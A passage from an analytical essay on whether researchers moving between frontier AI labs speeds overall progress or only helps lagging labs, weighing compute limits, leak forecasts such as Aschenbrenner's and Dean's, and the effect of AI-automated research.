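Movement may also delay the frontier before advancing it. Lab B cannot add a new method to a model it has already trained. Ho, at Epoch AI, points out that even a company that instantly understood a rival's innovations would need a new training run, which might take three months. Until B finishes that run, A still has the best model, so any delay in A's schedule delays the frontier by the same amount.

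The gain also lasts only until B would have found the 1.5 on its own. The example leaves out the researcher's future work, which A loses and B gains.

### Do improvements really multiply?

The example depends above all on the assumption that improvements multiply. If two methods fix the same weakness, a lab that has one gains less from the other. B's 1.4 and the recruit's 1.5 multiply to 2.1. If overlap reduced that by just over 7 percent, to less than 1.95, B would stay behind A and the frontier wouldn't move.

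A multiplier can also change with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study led by Gundlach, compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older recurrent network. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient in the smallest comparison and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. Extending the trend to about a third of GPT-3's compute gives a factor of more than 20,000, though this is a very long extrapolation because the largest experiments used about a hundred-thousandth of that amount. Still, the trend suggests that a method with a multiplier of 1.5 at one lab could have a higher or lower one at another lab that trains much larger or smaller models. Labs A and B avoid this problem because they have equal computing power.

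The same study gives a reason to think movement matters less than the example suggests. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the Transformer accounted for 72 percent of the efficiency gain at 2023 compute levels. Most of the rest came from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which labs can use to balance model size against training data. Researchers published both, so rivals could learn them without hiring anyone. Much of the yearly gain in efficiency may come from using these two advances in ever larger training runs.

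Ho thinks better data explains much of the remaining progress. A researcher can remember how the old lab filtered its text or which synthetic data worked best, but the new lab still has to build the dataset. A secret about data may therefore take longer to use than one that requires changing a line of code.

### The case that movement advances the frontier

The example illustrates one argument for the diffusion view, that a recruit can lead to new combinations of ideas. Ho also argues that catching up makes it easier to overtake the leader later. Labs with little compute have to be efficient, so they try risky methods that might save a great deal of compute, while a lab with a huge training run has more to lose from a failed experiment and may stick to what works. A researcher who moves from a small lab to a large one could therefore bring a method the large lab never tried. Ho notes that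 people often move in this direction, especially from universities to companies.

A secret that doesn't move the frontier at first can still have lasting effects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a stolen model gives its new owner one set of abilities, while a training method can improve every later model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. A rival that had learned of this method before publication could have made all its future models more useful. The same would apply to a method that a recruit brought.

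A second argument is that movement saves labs from repeating one another's failures. This could be worth a lot in AI because many ideas fail only at large scale, where tests are expensive. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that researchers need compute to develop and check new methods. If a recruit warns B about such a failure, B has more compute left for ideas that nobody has tried. Nobody seems to have argued in print that this speeds up progress at the AI frontier. The benefit would also be hard to measure, because there is no record of the experiments a lab decides not to run.

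Movement could also advance the frontier by increasing the number of labs able to look for the next breakthrough. Fallick and his colleagues made a similar argument about Silicon Valley's computer makers, but nobody seems to have applied it to frontier labs in detail. Suppose each lab independently has a 20 percent chance of finding a major new method in a given year. With two labs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36 percent. If a third lab reaches the same level, the chance rises to about 49 percent.

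### The case that movement only helps followers

Suppose the third lab in that calculation hires its researchers from the other two, so that the same people are spread over three labs and each lab's chance of success falls in proportion, from 20 to about 13 percent. The chance that at least one lab succeeds is then 35 percent, slightly lower than with two labs. Axios describes the leading companies as hiring from the same small pool of researchers. But the pool can grow, because high pay attracts people from universities and other industries, and new researchers learn from experienced ones.

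A stronger argument for the reallocation view is that labs are limited by computing power, not know-how. In the example, B overtakes A only if it has at least 93 percent as much compute. With a tenth as much, its 4.2 would be worth only 0.42 on A's scale, and a recruit with a multiplier of 1.5 could not close that gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly argue that a stolen training recipe is useful only to a company with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out.

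Ho concludes that compute does the most to determine which companies can compete at the frontier. He cites a finding that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10 percent. Spillovers of that size are valuable, but Ho doubts they could make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes a study of 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. Matthias Mertens and his colleagues attributed differences in performance to training compute, progress shared across the field, and company-specific advantages. At the frontier, training compute alone explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences. Away from the frontier, companies' own techniques mattered much more. If these findings hold, hiring should help a follower get more out of limited compute but do much less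 to improve the best model.

The study explains differences between models, though, and does not measure what a lab gains from a recruit. A lab also needs know-how to use large amounts of compute well, as Meta found with Llama 4. When the leading labs have similar amounts of compute, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do, even a small advantage in know-how can decide which is ahead.

The last argument is that labs duplicate one another's work, so a new lab may already have found much of what a recruit brings. Nobody seems to have made this argument about hiring in print, but there is evidence of duplication. Google DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws in 2022, and Buck Shlegeris writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew them. If so, a major improvement was already in use, or at least available,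 at all three labs, and anyone who moved among them would have brought nothing new about it.

Movement can make duplication worse. Once labs A and B both have all four improvements, each has a total of 5.46, and a move between them adds nothing until one finds something new. If their researchers have learned to look in the same places, both labs may then find the same thing. Frequent moves therefore reduce the differences between labs that made the first moves valuable.

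The diffusion view is most convincing when labs have similar computing power and different secrets. The reallocation view fits better when one lab has far more computing power, or when the labs already know much the same things. The three leading American labs have similar computing power and similar knowledge, so a single move between them could change which one leads but probably wouldn't advance the frontier by more than a few weeks.

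### Leaks in forecasts of AI progress

People who forecast AI progress have mostly treated leaks as a matter of national security and paid less attention to ordinary hiring. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out an influential early version of this view in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *Lock down the labs*, he predicted that secret training methods would soon be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. Because the leading labs had stopped publishing, he expected them to pull far ahead of everyone else unless their secrets leaked.

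Aschenbrenner thought leaks were very likely. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, that they talked at parties, and that a Chinese lab could offer any of them $100 million to switch sides. He had heard that ByteDance had emailed almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to recruit them. But he believed labs could protect their secrets, because probably only dozens of people needed to know the details of any one breakthrough.

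Two years later, the wide gaps that Aschenbrenner expected have not appeared. The leading American labs are often weeks apart, and Chinese labs are months behind. He made an exception for leaks, so the narrow gaps don't prove him wrong, but published methods and distillation could explain them just as well. Companies did make the enormous offers he expected, though some of the largest came from Meta, an American company.

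His estimate of 10 to 100 times is also hard to reconcile with what insiders seem to know. Shlegeris, who works at the safety organization Redwood Research, estimated in May 2026 that access to a frontier company's private information was about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company staff he asked gave similar answers. He doubts that the companies have much "secret sauce", since open models are not far behind despite having less compute and worse data. However, he was judging how useful the information is for AI safety, and a rival lab would care much more about training methods. He also notes that distillation can make open models look closer to the frontier than their developers' methods are.

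*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. Its researchers live with people from other AI companies, and many of its secrets are "simple enough to relay verbally." Yet the rivals don't catch up, because OpenBrain is using its best models to speed up its own research. In July 2027 they release systems that approach what OpenBrain had in January. In this scenario, a leak helps a follower less than it used to, since the leader has moved on by the time the follower can use it. The scenario assumes a clear leader, however, and no real lab had such a lead in 2026.

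The scenario's background papers deal with hiring more directly. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated that about 1,000 employees of a leading American company had broad access to its methods and could probably reproduce secrets from memory, and he mentioned poaching as one reason this matters. He counted a leak as serious once it reached one kilobyte of the ten most important kilobytes of text from the past month. That is less than 200 words, which a researcher could easily memorize.

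These forecasts treat staff moves as one of several ways secrets get out, along with spying, hacking and gossip. None of them separately estimates how much staff moves speed up AI progress as a whole.

### When AI does the research

If AI systems do most of the research, more of a lab's know-how will stay in its code, records and models, which employees can't take with them. In *AI 2027*, when researchers suggest an idea in June 2027, the AIs often reply immediately that they tested it thoroughly three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. A departing researcher might remember a few of those results, while the old lab's models could search all of them.

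Axios reports that some researchers expect their expertise to command such high pay for only a limited time, because AI may take over more of the work of building new models. Data in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* show early signs of this change. Among people who work on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the share of working days on which they added code that would normally take a very large effort rose from about 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 percent a year later.

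Faster research would also make a recruit's knowledge go out of date sooner. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain's methods are improving ten times as fast by June 2027 as they would with human researchers alone. Someone who took two weeks off between jobs would then miss progress that human researchers alone would have needed more than four months to make. In the example of labs A and B, if the whole field moved ten times faster, the 12 days gained would shrink to just over one day.

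For a rival that had not automated its research, even a month-old secret from the leader might be worth ten months of the rival's own work. Shlegeris similarly expects insiders to have a much larger advantage once AI greatly speeds up research, since a leader confident of its position would have less reason to release its models and gossip might stop. He points out that OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months. At that point, a researcher who left the leader could help a follower more than anyone can today, provided the follower had enough compute.

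Far fewer people may know those secrets, though. Dean forecast that during 2027 automation would let a leading lab cut the number of staff with access to its latest methods tenfold, to about 200, and then to around 100 by the end of the year.

Human judgment may keep its value longer than knowledge of methods. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its engineers even after AI takes over coding, because they can manage teams of AIs and choose which questions to pursue. In a July 2026 report that Epoch AI summarizes, Phil Trammell argues that progress could stay limited even with millions of AI researchers, because someone has to divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. A person who had learned to do this well at one lab would have tacit knowledge that a rival would want.

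AI models may become a more important way for know-how to spread. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that can write training code and run experiments, so a rival can buy some of the skill it once had to recruit. If those models can rediscover a method in days, hiring someone who already knows it saves only days. Copying a lab's best internal model would save far more time, because the thief would gain a research workforce as well as a list of secrets. For this reason, the spies in *AI 2027*, who at first take only OpenBrain's methods, eventually steal the model.
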